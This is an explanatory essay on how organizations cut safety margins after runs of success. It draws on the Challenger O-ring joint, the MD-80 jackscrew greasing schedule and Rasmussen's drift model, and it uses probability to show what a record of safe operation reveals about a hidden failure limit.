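# Shrinking safety margins after success: rational experimentation and its limits

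## Safety margins, unseen limits and the Challenger accident

A safety margin is the distance between a system's normal operation and the point at which it would fail. Engineers design margins into bridges, aircraft and power stations because they cannot foresee every load or flaw, and managers keep less exact ones, such as second inspections, spare capacity and time to check. Margins tend to shrink after success. After years without an accident, the people in charge of a system begin to regard part of its strength as surplus and use it to carry heavier loads, cut costs or speed up the schedule. A much-studied case is the American space shuttle, which flew 24 successful missions before *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch in January 1986. Companies that release increasingly capable AI models, using the experience from each to prepare the next, face a similar choice about how much margin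 to keep.

Suppose a bridge is rated for 10 tonnes but can hold 30. Its limit, the load beyond which it fails badly, is 30 tonnes, but nobody who drives across knows that. A 10-tonne truck leaves a margin of 20 tonnes. Engineers often express this as the ratio of the limit to the load, called the safety factor, which here is three. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on *Challenger*, the physicist Richard Feynman gave the usual reasons for having a safety factor: a load may be heavier than expected, and the material may contain flaws.

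This protection costs money both when the bridge is built and while it is in use. A bridge that holds 30 tonnes needs more steel than one that holds 15, and the town pays for that steel once. The cautious rating adds a cost every day, because each 12-tonne truck it excludes must take a longer road or make two trips. The benefit is invisible on days when no truck is overweight and no beam is flawed, because a bridge with 20 tonnes to spare then performs exactly like one with 2 tonnes to spare.

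The town also cannot easily find out how much spare strength its bridge has. The sure way to find a bridge's limit is to load it until it breaks, which destroys the bridge. *Failure tests on concrete bridges* (2017) reviewed such experiments and found only 40, on 30 bridges, because they are difficult and often expensive. The bridges generally proved stronger than traditional calculations predicted, so an official who suspects that a rating is too cautious will often be right. This is a large part of why cutting the margin looks sensible. But the general finding may not hold for the official's own bridge, given its age and state of repair. In the shuttle program, people could not agree even roughly on the risk. Feynman found estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle that ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers.

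Suppose the town now allows a 12-tonne truck across and, since nothing happens, a 14-tonne truck a month later. Each crossing is a probe, because it loads the bridge closer to its limit than before and shows that the limit that day was above 12 tonnes, or above 14. This is true even if nobody intends to test the bridge, as the clerk who signs the permit may only want to help a haulier.

### Three ways to cut a margin

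People speak of a smaller margin in three situations, and the differences matter for what an uneventful day can teach.

The simplest way to shrink a safety margin is to increase the load. When heavier trucks cross an unchanged bridge, the operator at least knows how much the load has increased, even if not how much margin remains. NASA planned such an increase for the shuttle's main engines. They had been running at 104 percent of their rated power for most of each flight, and heavier payloads would require 109 percent. Feynman reported that, based on the available data about the material, turbine blades would crack in about half the time at the higher setting.

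A margin also shrinks when someone weakens a safeguard or does less testing. Suppose the trucks still weigh 10 tonnes, but the town closes its weighbridge or sends an inspector every five years instead of every year. The beams are no weaker that day, but the town has lost its protection against overweight trucks or is less likely to find a crack while it is small. The shuttle's solid rocket motors had limited testing from the start. According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, engineers ran fewer tests on them than on liquid-fuel engines because each test cost more. George Hardy, who had managed the booster project at Marshall, later thought the tests had been too few and too mild by the standard of the earlier Saturn rockets.

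The remaining case is the acceptance of damage that the design did not foresee. Feynman explained it with the example of a bridge built to withstand three times its expected load. If a crack appears a third of the way through a beam under the expected load, then "there was no safety factor at all", even though the beam could have cracked three times as deep. The factor of three came from a calculation in which the beams do not crack under ordinary traffic. The crack proves that calculation wrong, so engineers can no longer use it to estimate how far the bridge is from collapse, and the true margin may be large or nearly gone.

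Feynman accepted that some machines could keep flying with cracks, because engineers can set a safety margin for damage they understand. He noted that the US aviation regulator was considering rules that would count the time a cracked turbine blade takes to break as part of its safe life, if tested materials and known models supported the analysis. He objected that shuttle officials claimed such a margin without understanding the damage, which mattered most for a rubber seal.

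### The joint and its two rings

Two solid-fuel boosters supplied about 80 percent of the shuttle's thrust at liftoff and burned for roughly two minutes. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) noted that the crew could not abort the flight and survive while the boosters were burning. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the motors in Utah and sent each one by rail in four segments to the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where workers stacked the segments on end. Three field joints connected the segments of each booster. In each joint, a steel tongue (the tang) around the rim of the upper segment fitted into a groove (the clevis) around the rim of the lower one, and 177 steel pins held the two together.

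Two rubber O-rings kept the burning gas inside the motor. They ran around the 12-foot-wide case, one behind the other, and each was a little over a quarter of an inch (7 millimeters) thick. A layer of putty on the inner side shielded them from the heat. The Commission's chapter *The Cause of the Accident* describes how the designers intended the seal to work. At ignition, pressure inside the motor would push on the putty, which would move like a piston and compress the air in front of it. The air would force the first, or primary, ring into the gap between tang and clevis and close it. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring would do the same job.

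The ring had to seal quickly because the pressure that seated it also bent the steel around it. In 1977 Thiokol's engineers filled a motor case with water at high pressure and found that the tang and the inner side of the clevis bent away from each other, instead of pressing together as they had expected. They called this effect joint rotation. According to the Commission, the gap at the primary ring could widen by 0.029 inches (0.7 millimeters) in the first 0.6 seconds of a launch. Ideally the ring sealed within the first 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, before the gap had opened far.

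Joint rotation also undermined the backup, because a wide enough gap could keep the secondary ring from pressing firmly against the metal. Engineers at Marshall, the NASA center in Alabama responsible for the boosters, objected to the design in writing in 1978 and 1979, according to the Commission's chapter *An Accident Rooted in History*. In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", the label for a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. Several managers still believed that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst combinations of dimensions.

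Hot gas could burn a ring, which is called erosion, or leak past it, which is called blow-by. An eroded ring may still have sealed, but blow-by means that the ring failed to seal, at least for a moment. Much of the trouble started in the putty. After stacking a joint, workers pumped air between the two rings to check for leaks, and the air could blow holes through the putty. At ignition, such a hole let the gas through as a narrow jet, which cut into the primary ring at one spot. Early in 1984 NASA settled on a higher pressure for the leak check so that the putty could not hide a faulty ring, but this change probably made damage to the seal more common. The Commission found that more than half the missions from then on had erosion or blow-by in a field joint.

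Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. Inspectors found the first erosion after the second flight, in November 1981, and as further cases followed, both organizations raised the amount of damage they would accept. They justified this by citing a safety margin. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and in the laboratory a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held a pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch. The Commission reported that officials relied on this difference of 0.005 inches to approve flights on which they expected that some erosion might occur.

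Feynman found that the formula officials used to predict erosion was a curve fitted to scattered data. Some measurements were twice the value on the curve, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. With that much scatter, five thousandths of an inch is little comfort. His second objection, which seems more damaging, was that blow-by had shown a ring could fail to seal even when the gas had burned only part of it or none of it. The depth of erosion gave no information about how close a ring was to this kind of failure, only about how close it was to being burned through.

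### 28 January 1986

On the afternoon before *Challenger*'s tenth launch, engineers at Thiokol learned that the night in Florida would be exceptionally cold. In a telephone conference that evening, the company advised Marshall not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 Celsius). Thiokol's management then reversed the advice, although the company's engineers still objected. The Commission found, in its chapter *The Contributing Cause of the Accident*, that the senior NASA officials who gave the final approval did not know about the original recommendation or the engineers' continued opposition.

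The shuttle lifted off at 11:38 the next morning. The air temperature was 36 degrees Fahrenheit (2 Celsius), 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch. Film from the launch pad shows a puff of gray smoke coming from the lowest field joint of the right-hand booster less than seven-tenths of a second after ignition, and eight more puffs, increasingly black, over the next two seconds. The smoke then stopped, but at about 58 seconds a flame appeared at the same place. It burned into the large external tank of liquid hydrogen and oxygen. At 73 seconds into the flight, the fuel ignited and the shuttle broke apart. All seven people aboard died.

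Cold rubber was central to the explanation. A compressed O-ring at 75 degrees Fahrenheit springs back five times as readily as one at 30 degrees, and the Commission estimated that the coldest part of the failed joint had been at about 28. The rings were probably too stiff to follow the metal as the gap opened. The Commission blamed a design that was far too sensitive to temperature, and also to the exact dimensions of the parts, the wear from reuse, the behavior of the putty and the flexing of the booster at liftoff. The joint's limit therefore shifted with the weather and from one assembled joint to the next, unlike the imaginary bridge's fixed limit of 30 tonnes. Launching on a colder day was enough to make the flight a probe of that limit, even if nobody at NASA had decided to take a bolder step.

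The Rogers Commission, appointed by President Reagan and chaired by former Secretary of State William Rogers, concluded that managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to see that the joint was a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. *The Challenger Accident* disputes this, arguing that the Commission dismissed the testimony of Marshall's staff, who had studied the joint at length, concluded that it was safe, taken steps to improve it and reported all this to their superiors. This account calls for some caution because it relies on the recollections of people with reputations to defend. But the Commission's own evidence supports it on one point. Marshall's project managers did believe, as the Commission acknowledged, that they had ample margin to fly with eroded rings.

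Scholars still disagree about how capable people came to believe that. The organization theorists William Starbuck and Frances Milliken argued in 1988 that NASA had in effect been experimenting, with a plausible reason for each step. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later traced the same decisions to a working culture in which departures from the design had come to look normal. The remedy depends on which explanation is closer to the truth. If engineers learn sensibly from experience but run into a limit they cannot see, they need a better rule about when to stop, but such a rule may achieve little in a group that no longer recognizes a warning. Marshall's booster manager did place a formal constraint on launches in the summer of 1985 because of damage to a secondary ring, but then waived it for six flights in a row before *Challenger*'s last.

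## The argument that organizations experiment by cutting margins

Each time Marshall's booster manager waived the launch constraint, every earlier shuttle flight had returned safely. How much weight that record deserved depends on what a success implies about the next attempt. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, distinguished three theories, in which a success leaves the chance of another success unchanged, lowers it, or raises it. People hold all three in ordinary life, and each is correct under some conditions.

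A success gives people no new information about risk if they already know the odds and the odds stay the same. If a fair die shows no six in ten throws, the chance of a six on the eleventh is still one in six. Likewise, an engineer who fully trusts a calculated failure rate has no reason to relax after a good flight or panic after a bad one.

If people respond to success by taking less care, another success becomes less likely. They may skip an inspection, move experienced staff to another project or load the system more heavily. Success can also weaken the system directly, as when each truck that crosses a bridge makes a hidden crack a little longer.

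A success makes another more likely if people use the experience to improve, because crews become practiced and engineers repair small faults. Success can also justify more confidence in a system that has not changed. A bridge is no stronger after a 12-tonne truck has crossed it, but there is more reason to expect it to hold a second 12-tonne truck. The crossing is much weaker evidence that the bridge will hold a 14-tonne truck.

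NASA's managers acted on the belief that success made further success more likely. Feynman noticed that they took the safe return of flights with damaged seals as evidence that the next flight would be safe. In his appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, he also found them inconsistent. They declined to estimate the shuttle's reliability from NASA's earlier experience, which included accidents and near accidents, yet they cited the agency's successful missions to support their own, far more optimistic figure. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, cites the writer Adam Higginbotham's finding that the program's successes led many at NASA to think of themselves and the agency as almost infallible.

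Acting on this belief can make it false. Managers who conclude from ten good flights that a system is stronger than it needs to be will look for something to trim, so the eleventh flight will differ from the ten that gave them confidence. In Starbuck and Milliken's account, success repeatedly makes people more confident, and they respond with changes that make further success less likely.

### Why each cut seems reasonable

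Starbuck and Milliken traced the cuts to the different responsibilities of engineers and managers. Engineers are responsible for making things work, so when they are unsure how strong a part must be, they make it stronger than they think necessary. Managers are responsible for cost and schedule. Operating the system gives people reason to think it could do without some of the extra strength. A manager can then fairly ask why the organization still pays for it, and an engineer who wants to keep it has no accident to cite. The organization cuts the margin, the next attempt succeeds, and people use that success to justify another cut. Starbuck and Milliken called this process fine-tuning. "Margin fine-tuning" is a clearer name, because AI developers use "fine-tuning" for the further training of a model.

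Some of these cuts are sensible. As designers learn more about the true loads and the material, a smaller safety factor may give the same protection.

Engineers, as well as managers, cut margins. In a magazine published by NASA (2013), the historian Stephen Johnson cites the engineer Henry Petroski's view that success encourages engineers to reduce margins, partly to save money and partly to produce a more elegant design. Johnson adds that reviews and cross-checks had made spacecraft more dependable but also more expensive, and that engineers and managers both cut back on safety measures when under pressure to reduce costs.

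The maintenance of an airliner's tail shows how far such steps can go. On the MD-80, a motor turns a long screw (the jackscrew), which drives a nut up or down to tilt the horizontal part of the tail. The threads carry a load of about 5,000 pounds, and without grease they wear away. In *Why we need new accident models*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker followed the greasing schedule over three decades. In the mid-1960s the manufacturer, Douglas, recommended greasing the screw on the MD-80's predecessor every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval was 700 hours by 1985, and it rose to 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 the schedule changed to once every eight months, which for Alaska Airlines meant about 2,550 hours. In 2000 the mechanism failed on the airline's flight 261, and the aircraft crashed into the Pacific.

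After 1985 no single step lengthened the interval by more than about 60 percent, but by the end it was roughly eight times the original. Committees of regulators, manufacturers and airlines developed the maintenance standards, and Dekker considers each decision rational given what the decision-makers knew at the time. The gains were also much easier for them to see than the losses. An airline can immediately count the hours and money it saves by greasing a screw less often, but nobody can easily measure how much safety it has given up. Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, attributed this imbalance to organizations measuring performance over short periods but observing safety only indirectly, over long ones. A manager who considers only measured results can therefore cut safety margins too far without being greedy or careless.

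### What such experiments can teach

If these cuts are experiments, they are badly designed, because a working organization changes many things at once and nobody can tell which change produced the outcome. Alaska Airlines, for example, was also lengthening the interval between checks for worn threads. Douglas had recommended a check every 3,600 flight hours, but the airline's interval went from 5,000 hours in 1985 to about 9,550 in 1996. Less grease could speed up the wear, and fewer checks made mechanics less likely to find it.

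The wrecked screw showed no evidence of adequate greasing at the last scheduled service, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. Under the original schedule, one missed service would have left it without fresh grease for 600 or 700 hours. The short interval had therefore protected the aircraft against a mechanic's lapse as well as ordinary wear. The airline could not learn what it had lost from years of safe flights after properly completed services, because that protection mattered only when someone missed a service or did it badly.

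Small cuts make the results even harder to interpret. Suppose a cut doubles the risk of an accident from 1 in 1,000 flights to 1 in 500. The chance of completing 100 flights without an accident falls only from about 90 percent to 82 percent, so the organization will probably see no accidents either way. Dekker, drawing on the organizational psychologist Karl Weick, similarly argues that a safe outcome may owe more to chance variation in other factors than to the decision that people credit for it. A single large cut would give a clearer result, but it would be more dangerous, and more people would object to it.

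Organizations can also fail to keep evidence they have already gathered. Nobody required MD-80 mechanics to record the wear they measured, and even the manufacturer had shown no interest in the figures. At the accident aircraft's last check, in 1997, the play between nut and screw was exactly the permitted limit of 0.040 inches. A later measurement showed less play, and the airline returned the aircraft to service without replacing the parts. A series of readings might have shown how fast the threads were wearing.

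Starbuck and Milliken also described acclimatization, in which people gradually get used to a danger that has not yet hurt them. Someone who has grown more confident after ten safe flights can grow less confident when bad news arrives, but someone who has become acclimatized may no longer recognize the news as bad. Dekker notes that before 1985, failing to check the MD-80's threads every 2,500 hours could have counted as an incident. By 1996 the approved schedule allowed almost four times as long between checks. Mechanics often greased the screw at night, outdoors, from the basket of a lift truck, working through panels that barely admitted one hand, and one had taken to wearing a head lamp. They had no reason to report these conditions, because this was how they normally did the job. Shuttle officials' acceptance of increasing O-ring erosion suggests a similar adjustment.

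Starbuck and Milliken concluded that people may need disasters to halt mistaken progress. Little in ordinary operation forces anyone to reconsider when successes keep coming, the results are ambiguous, and the warnings have become routine. In *Unlearning Ineffective or Obsolete Technologies*, Starbuck (1996) later argued more broadly that people often have to discover that their current beliefs are unreliable before they can learn something new.

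In principle, a test can reveal this without a disaster. Engineers who load a spare part until it breaks also get a result that is hard to explain away. But the shuttle's history somewhat supports the pessimistic view. Thiokol's 1977 pressure test revealed joint rotation, and the program still flew with that joint for almost five years.

### Reasonable steps and eventual failure

Starbuck and Milliken claimed that each cut has a plausible reason behind it, and that the cuts continue until a serious failure occurs. Readers often treat these as one claim, but a person can accept that each cut is reasonable and still deny that the series must end in a serious failure.

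Suppose again that a bridge can hold 30 tonnes and the town currently allows 10. If the town raises the permitted load by 2 tonnes every month, the eleventh increase takes it past 30 tonnes. If the town instead raises it by 2 tonnes, then by 1, then by half a tonne, and keeps halving the increase, the permitted load never quite reaches 14 tonnes, so the bridge stands as long as it keeps its strength. In both cases officials can cite the last safe crossing as a reason for the next increase.

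The same holds when nobody knows the limit. Call the probability that the next cut crosses the limit, given that all earlier cuts did not, the next-step risk. If the successive risks are *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on, the chance of surviving *n* cuts is

(1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *r*ₙ).

If the next cut always carries a 2 percent risk of failure, the chance of surviving 50 cuts is about 36 percent, and it approaches zero as the cuts continue. If the risk starts at 2 percent and halves with each cut, the chance of never failing is about 96 percent, however many cuts follow. As long as no single cut is certain to fail, eventual failure is certain only if the sum of the risks grows without bound.

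Reasonable steps therefore lead to certain failure only if the cuts continue and the risk doesn't fall too quickly. Nobody can restore the margin in the meantime, for example by redesigning a weak part. People must also either receive no warning before the limit or fail to act on one. A town whose bridge sags visibly under 20 tonnes has a chance to stop before the bridge collapses under 30. This is why acclimatization matters so much to the theory. Without it, the argument would apply mainly to systems that fail without warning, unlike the shuttle's joint, which had given plenty.

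A series of margin cuts can end in failure even if every cut was reasonable. A 2 percent risk may be worth taking for a large enough gain, and an organization that takes many such risks should expect one to go wrong.

### Rasmussen's model of drift

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen suggested why the cuts might continue. He pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. If work crosses the economic boundary, the organization fails financially; if it crosses the workload boundary, staff face more work than they can accept; and if it crosses the boundary of safe operation, an accident may follow.

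Management pushes for efficiency, which moves work away from financial failure. Workers look for ways to save effort, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures tend to move it toward the boundary of safe operation. Meanwhile people keep varying how they do their jobs, and Rasmussen compared these local variations to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Under steady pressure, the variations produce drift. He thought that work would "very likely" migrate toward the safety boundary, which is a more cautious claim than saying that the process continues until a serious failure.

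In this model, people can cut margins without concluding anything from past success. A mechanic who finds a quicker way to do a job will probably keep using it whether or not the airline has had a good year. In Starbuck and Milliken's account, success changes what people believe, and those beliefs lead to the next cut. Both explanations can be true, but if an organization cuts its margins just as fast after bad results as after good ones, pressure explains the cuts better than misplaced confidence does.

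Rasmussen also gave more attention to cuts whose combined effect nobody sees. Designers of hazardous systems usually provide several safeguards, so one can fail without causing an accident. Someone who weakens one safeguard therefore sees no immediate effect. Whether the change is safe depends on what other people have done to the remaining safeguards.

Rasmussen illustrated this with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. His diagram of the accident includes added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers, all of which made the ship less stable. It also shows time pressure on the crew and the ship's transfer to Zeebrugge, where docking required a different procedure. People in separate departments and companies made these choices to save money or time in their own part of the work.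 This was an experiment only in a loose sense, because no one person knew everything that had changed, but it was still probing, since the ferry operated closer to its limit than before.

Rasmussen was skeptical of the usual remedy, a larger safety margin, because he expected people to adapt to it and use it up. If enlarging the margin also made the final loss of control more abrupt, the system could end up less safe. Safety campaigns could counter the drift toward the boundary of safe operation, but only while someone kept up the pressure. He preferred to identify the boundary, make it visible to workers and let them practice coping with it. He argued that operating close to a known boundary might be safer than relying on a large margin that would shrink unpredictably.

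This advice suits a driver who can feel the tires begin to slip, but it is harder to apply to the shuttle's joint, whose limit shifted from launch to launch.

### Whether the theory can be refuted

If the theory is that organizations keep fine-tuning their margins until a serious failure occurs, with no time limit, a defender can say of any safe organization that it has not failed yet. No record of safety, however long, could then refute the theory, which is a serious weakness.

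The choice of cases adds to the problem. Researchers studied *Challenger*, Alaska Airlines flight 261 and the Zeebrugge ferry because all three ended in disaster. An investigator who works backward from a wreck will often find a series of cuts to safety margins. An airline that lengthened a maintenance interval twice, became worried and stopped leaves no accident to investigate.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned Rasmussen's description into a computer model and reproduced the drift in a variety of scenarios. This shows that the pressures he described are enough to produce the drift. But the modelers built those pressures into the model, so the simulation cannot establish how often real organizations face them without an effective opposing force.

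Researchers can still test parts of the theory without waiting for a disaster by measuring maintenance intervals, permitted loads, inspection rates and spending on tests. If Starbuck and Milliken are right, margins should shrink after runs of success, and shrink faster where the savings are easy to see but the lost protection is not. After a serious accident, margins should recover for a while and then shrink again. UT News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* describes research by the management scholar Francisco Polidoro that fits the last prediction. In that research, a serious error turns a firm's attention toward safety, but the effect weakens as other priorities return.

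According to the theory, success leads organizations to cut their margins. An organization that kept its measured margins constant through a long run of success under heavy cost pressure would therefore count against it. So would an organization that cut its margin to a chosen level and then held it there for decades. A defender could reply that the second organization will eventually cut again, but would then need to give some idea of when.

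A more defensible version of the theory is that organizations keep cutting margins until something stops them, and that usually only a serious failure does. The first claim is nearly a truism, so the dispute is over the second. Test results, regulators, an engineer with the authority to refuse, or a rule fixed in advance could also stop the cuts. To find out how often they do, researchers would need to count the organizations that stopped in time, and accident reports do not list them.

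## What a run of successes shows about the limit

The shuttle flew 24 times without a loss, but even a very dangerous machine could have done that. How much this record shows about the safety of the next flight depends on whether that flight will resemble the earlier ones or go closer to the limit.

### Twenty-four flights at a constant risk

Suppose nothing changes between flights, so each has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, whatever happened on the others. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5 percent, 24 straight successes would happen about 29 percent of the time, and if *p* is 10 percent, about 8 percent of the time.

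Statisticians can also run this calculation in reverse to find the highest risk at which the record would still be plausible. If they call a record implausible when it had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring, the highest risk compatible with 24 successes is 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 11.7 percent. This is the 95 percent upper bound, and the true risk may be far lower.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace offered a rule for a single best guess of the chance that the next attempt fails. After *n* successes and no failures, that chance is 1/(*n* + 2), which for the shuttle is 1 in 26, or 3.8 percent. The rule assumes that, before the first attempt, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 was equally likely. Laplace illustrated it with the sunrise, which he calculated had already happened 1,826,213 times. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), he immediately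 added that the calculation suits only someone who knows nothing else about why the sun rises. The same caveat applies to rockets, because engineers know a good deal about them besides how often they have flown.

Twenty-four successful flights were only weak evidence for the managers' estimate of the risk, 1 in 100,000, over the engineers' 1 in 100. That many successes in a row was almost certain if the managers were right and about 79 percent likely if the engineers were. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally credible should then have favored the managers' by only 56 to 44.

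It takes about 300 flights without a loss to bring the upper bound on the risk down to 1 in 100, and the shuttle made only 135 flights in 30 years. Bringing it down to the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 flights without a loss, or some 820 years of daily launches. Feynman accepted that if the risk were as low as the managers claimed, every flight would be perfect and nobody could work out a precise figure from the record. But he argued that if the risk were much higher, troubles and near failures should appear within a reasonable number of flights, and at NASA they had.

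### NASA's estimates before and after

The managers' figure therefore cannot have come from the shuttle's own flights, and it did not come from the history of similar rockets either. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature design. He thought special care might bring the risk below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle also had two boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that these rockets had carried no crew, and that with a crew aboard the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

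Jones (2019), in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, describes a similar case. A contractor's study found that the boosters failed about once in 40 flights, but the study's sponsor at NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. Jones traces this attitude to the Apollo program. An early calculation had predicted that 30 astronauts would die before three came back safely from the Moon. NASA's administrator feared the effect of publishing such numbers, and the agency stopped calculating them. The landings then succeeded, which seemed to confirm that risk analysis was too pessimistic.

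According to Jones, NASA's chief engineer still put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight after *Challenger*. If that had been correct, the chance of a loss within the first 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000. One accident is therefore strong evidence against a rate that low, though it is only weak evidence for any exact rate.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), a later NASA analysis, used the program's risk model and 30 years of flight experience to estimate the shuttle's risk at each stage. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reproduces the results, which start at 1 in 12 for the first flight and then worsen to about 1 in 10. By this estimate, even the engineers had underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten.

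Estimates made after two accidents may be too high, because the analysts knew which dangers had turned out to matter. If the risk was 1 in 10, NASA was lucky to complete 24 flights. But that risk is plausible for a rocket, since Benjamin and colleagues count 390 failures in 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999, or about 9 percent. Hindsight can also mislead by making an accident look inevitable. The Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice* warned that neither the successful flights nor the loss of *Challenger* had been certain.

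The shuttle program's manager, John Shannon, said of the true risk that "there was no way to know at the time" (Pearlman, *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, 2011). He was right that nobody could have worked it out from 24 safe returns. But Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed analysis just before *Challenger*'s last flight would have found about a fifth of the actual risk, or roughly 1 in 50, which is still 2,000 times the managers' figure. Such underestimates are common with new rockets. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that analysts typically model a mature vehicle, from which testing and flight experience have already removed many of the early faults.

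The successes also did not make the shuttle much safer. Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers, and that it fell substantially only after disasters had exposed them. Engineers often expect a steadier decline, with risk falling a little on every flight as they find and fix faults. The redesign after *Challenger* cut the total risk by about 40 percent. When NASA later stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank, more debris struck the orbiter, and Benjamin and colleagues report that the total risk rose by about 80 percent. No shuttle was lost at the time, so a count of safe returns would not have revealed the change.

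### What people believed beforehand

Laplace's rule gives 1 in 26 only because of its prior, which is what it assumes before the first flight. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane used a different prior, which allows for the possibility that a system never fails. Suppose the odds of this are even at the start, and that Laplace's assumption holds otherwise. The formula in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) then gives a 1/(*n* + 2)² chance of failure on the next attempt after *n* successes. After 24 successes that is 1 in 676, which is 26 times lower than Laplace's estimate from the same flights.

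In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) looked for a forecast that depends less on such choices. They wanted to know how fast a company could safely expand a fleet of self-driving vehicles. In the simplest version of their method, an assessor states in advance only the probability that the design has no dangerous fault. For everything else, the method assumes whatever would make the forecast worst. The table shows how high that probability must be for an assessor to be 95 or 99 percent confident that no accident will happen in a given amount of further operation.

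| Further operation, relative to past safe operation | Prior belief needed for 95% confidence | Prior belief needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1/25 as much | 7% | 53% |
| 1/5 as much | 50% | 86% |
| The same amount | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times as much | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times as much | 95% | 99% |

The top row nearly matches the shuttle's position, with 24 flights completed and one about to start. An assessor who wanted 99 percent confidence in that flight had to start out believing that the design more likely than not had no dangerous fault. In the bottom row, nearly all of the assessor's confidence must come from something other than the record.

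Safe operation helps most when people use it to justify a modest amount of further operation, and then use that to justify a little more. Bishop and colleagues call this bootstrapping, and their calculations also show that the justified operation covers less time when a fleet is growing. Suppose an assessor has enough prior belief to justify five times as much further operation as has already taken place. With a fleet of constant size, one safe year then supports another five. If vehicles join the fleet at a steady rate from the start, it supports only about another year and a half, because more vehicles are on the road each month.

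The prior belief has to come from design work, testing and analysis, and these can be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. Once hot gas had burned a seal on the shuttle, it was hard to defend much belief that the design was faultless.

The result also depends on what people count as a success. The method in the table assumes a record with no mishaps, and Bishop and colleagues note that people doing safety work would usually want "mishap" to include potential accidents. If NASA had counted O-ring erosion as a mishap, its clean record would have ended with the second flight. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that lack a different kind of detail. These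 logs record that a driving monitor failed, but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an analyst tries to use them cautiously.

### Moving toward a hidden limit

All these calculations assume that the next attempt is like the earlier ones. In margin fine-tuning it is not, because each step takes the system closer to its limit. Suppose the limit is a fixed but unknown level *L*, and that operation has safely reached level *x*. This shows that *L* is greater than *x*, and nothing more. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability, judged before anyone began, that the limit is no higher than *x*. If the next step raises the level by *d*, the next-step risk is

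[*F*(*x* + *d*) − *F*(*x*)] / [1 − *F*(*x*)].

The numerator is the probability that the limit lies within the next step, and the denominator is the probability that it lies above the present level. A success rules out every limit up to *x* and leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining limits unchanged.

Suppose people know only that the limit is somewhere between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely (a uniform prior). Each successful one-unit step then makes the next one riskier. The first step has a 10 percent chance of crossing the limit. After people safely reach level 6, the limit must be in the remaining four units, so the next step has a 25 percent chance of crossing it. From level 8, the chance is 50 percent.

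Feynman compared flying again with poorly understood seal damage to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The comparison fits both ways of thinking about risk. If a player spins the cylinder before every shot, the chance of dying stays at 1 in 6. If the player spins it only once, the chance rises from 1 in 6 to 1 in 5 and then 1 in 4, much as the risk rises when someone moves step by step toward a limit under a uniform prior.

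The next-step risk behaves differently under other priors. Under an exponential prior, the chance that the limit lies beyond a given level shrinks by the same proportion with each unit, so the next-step risk never changes. Under a heavy-tailed prior, very high limits remain fairly plausible, and each success makes the next step look safer. The table compares the uniform prior with an exponential prior with a mean of 10 and a heavy-tailed prior in which the chance that the limit exceeds *x* is 10/(10 + *x*).

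| Prior for the limit | Risk of a one-unit step from level 0 | From level 6 | From level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 10 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Exponential | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Heavy-tailed | 9.1% | 5.9% | 5.3% |

Three engineers who held these priors would have agreed almost exactly about the risk of the first step. After eight successes, one would put the risk of failure on the next step at one half and another at about 1 in 19, even though all three had reasoned correctly from the same evidence.

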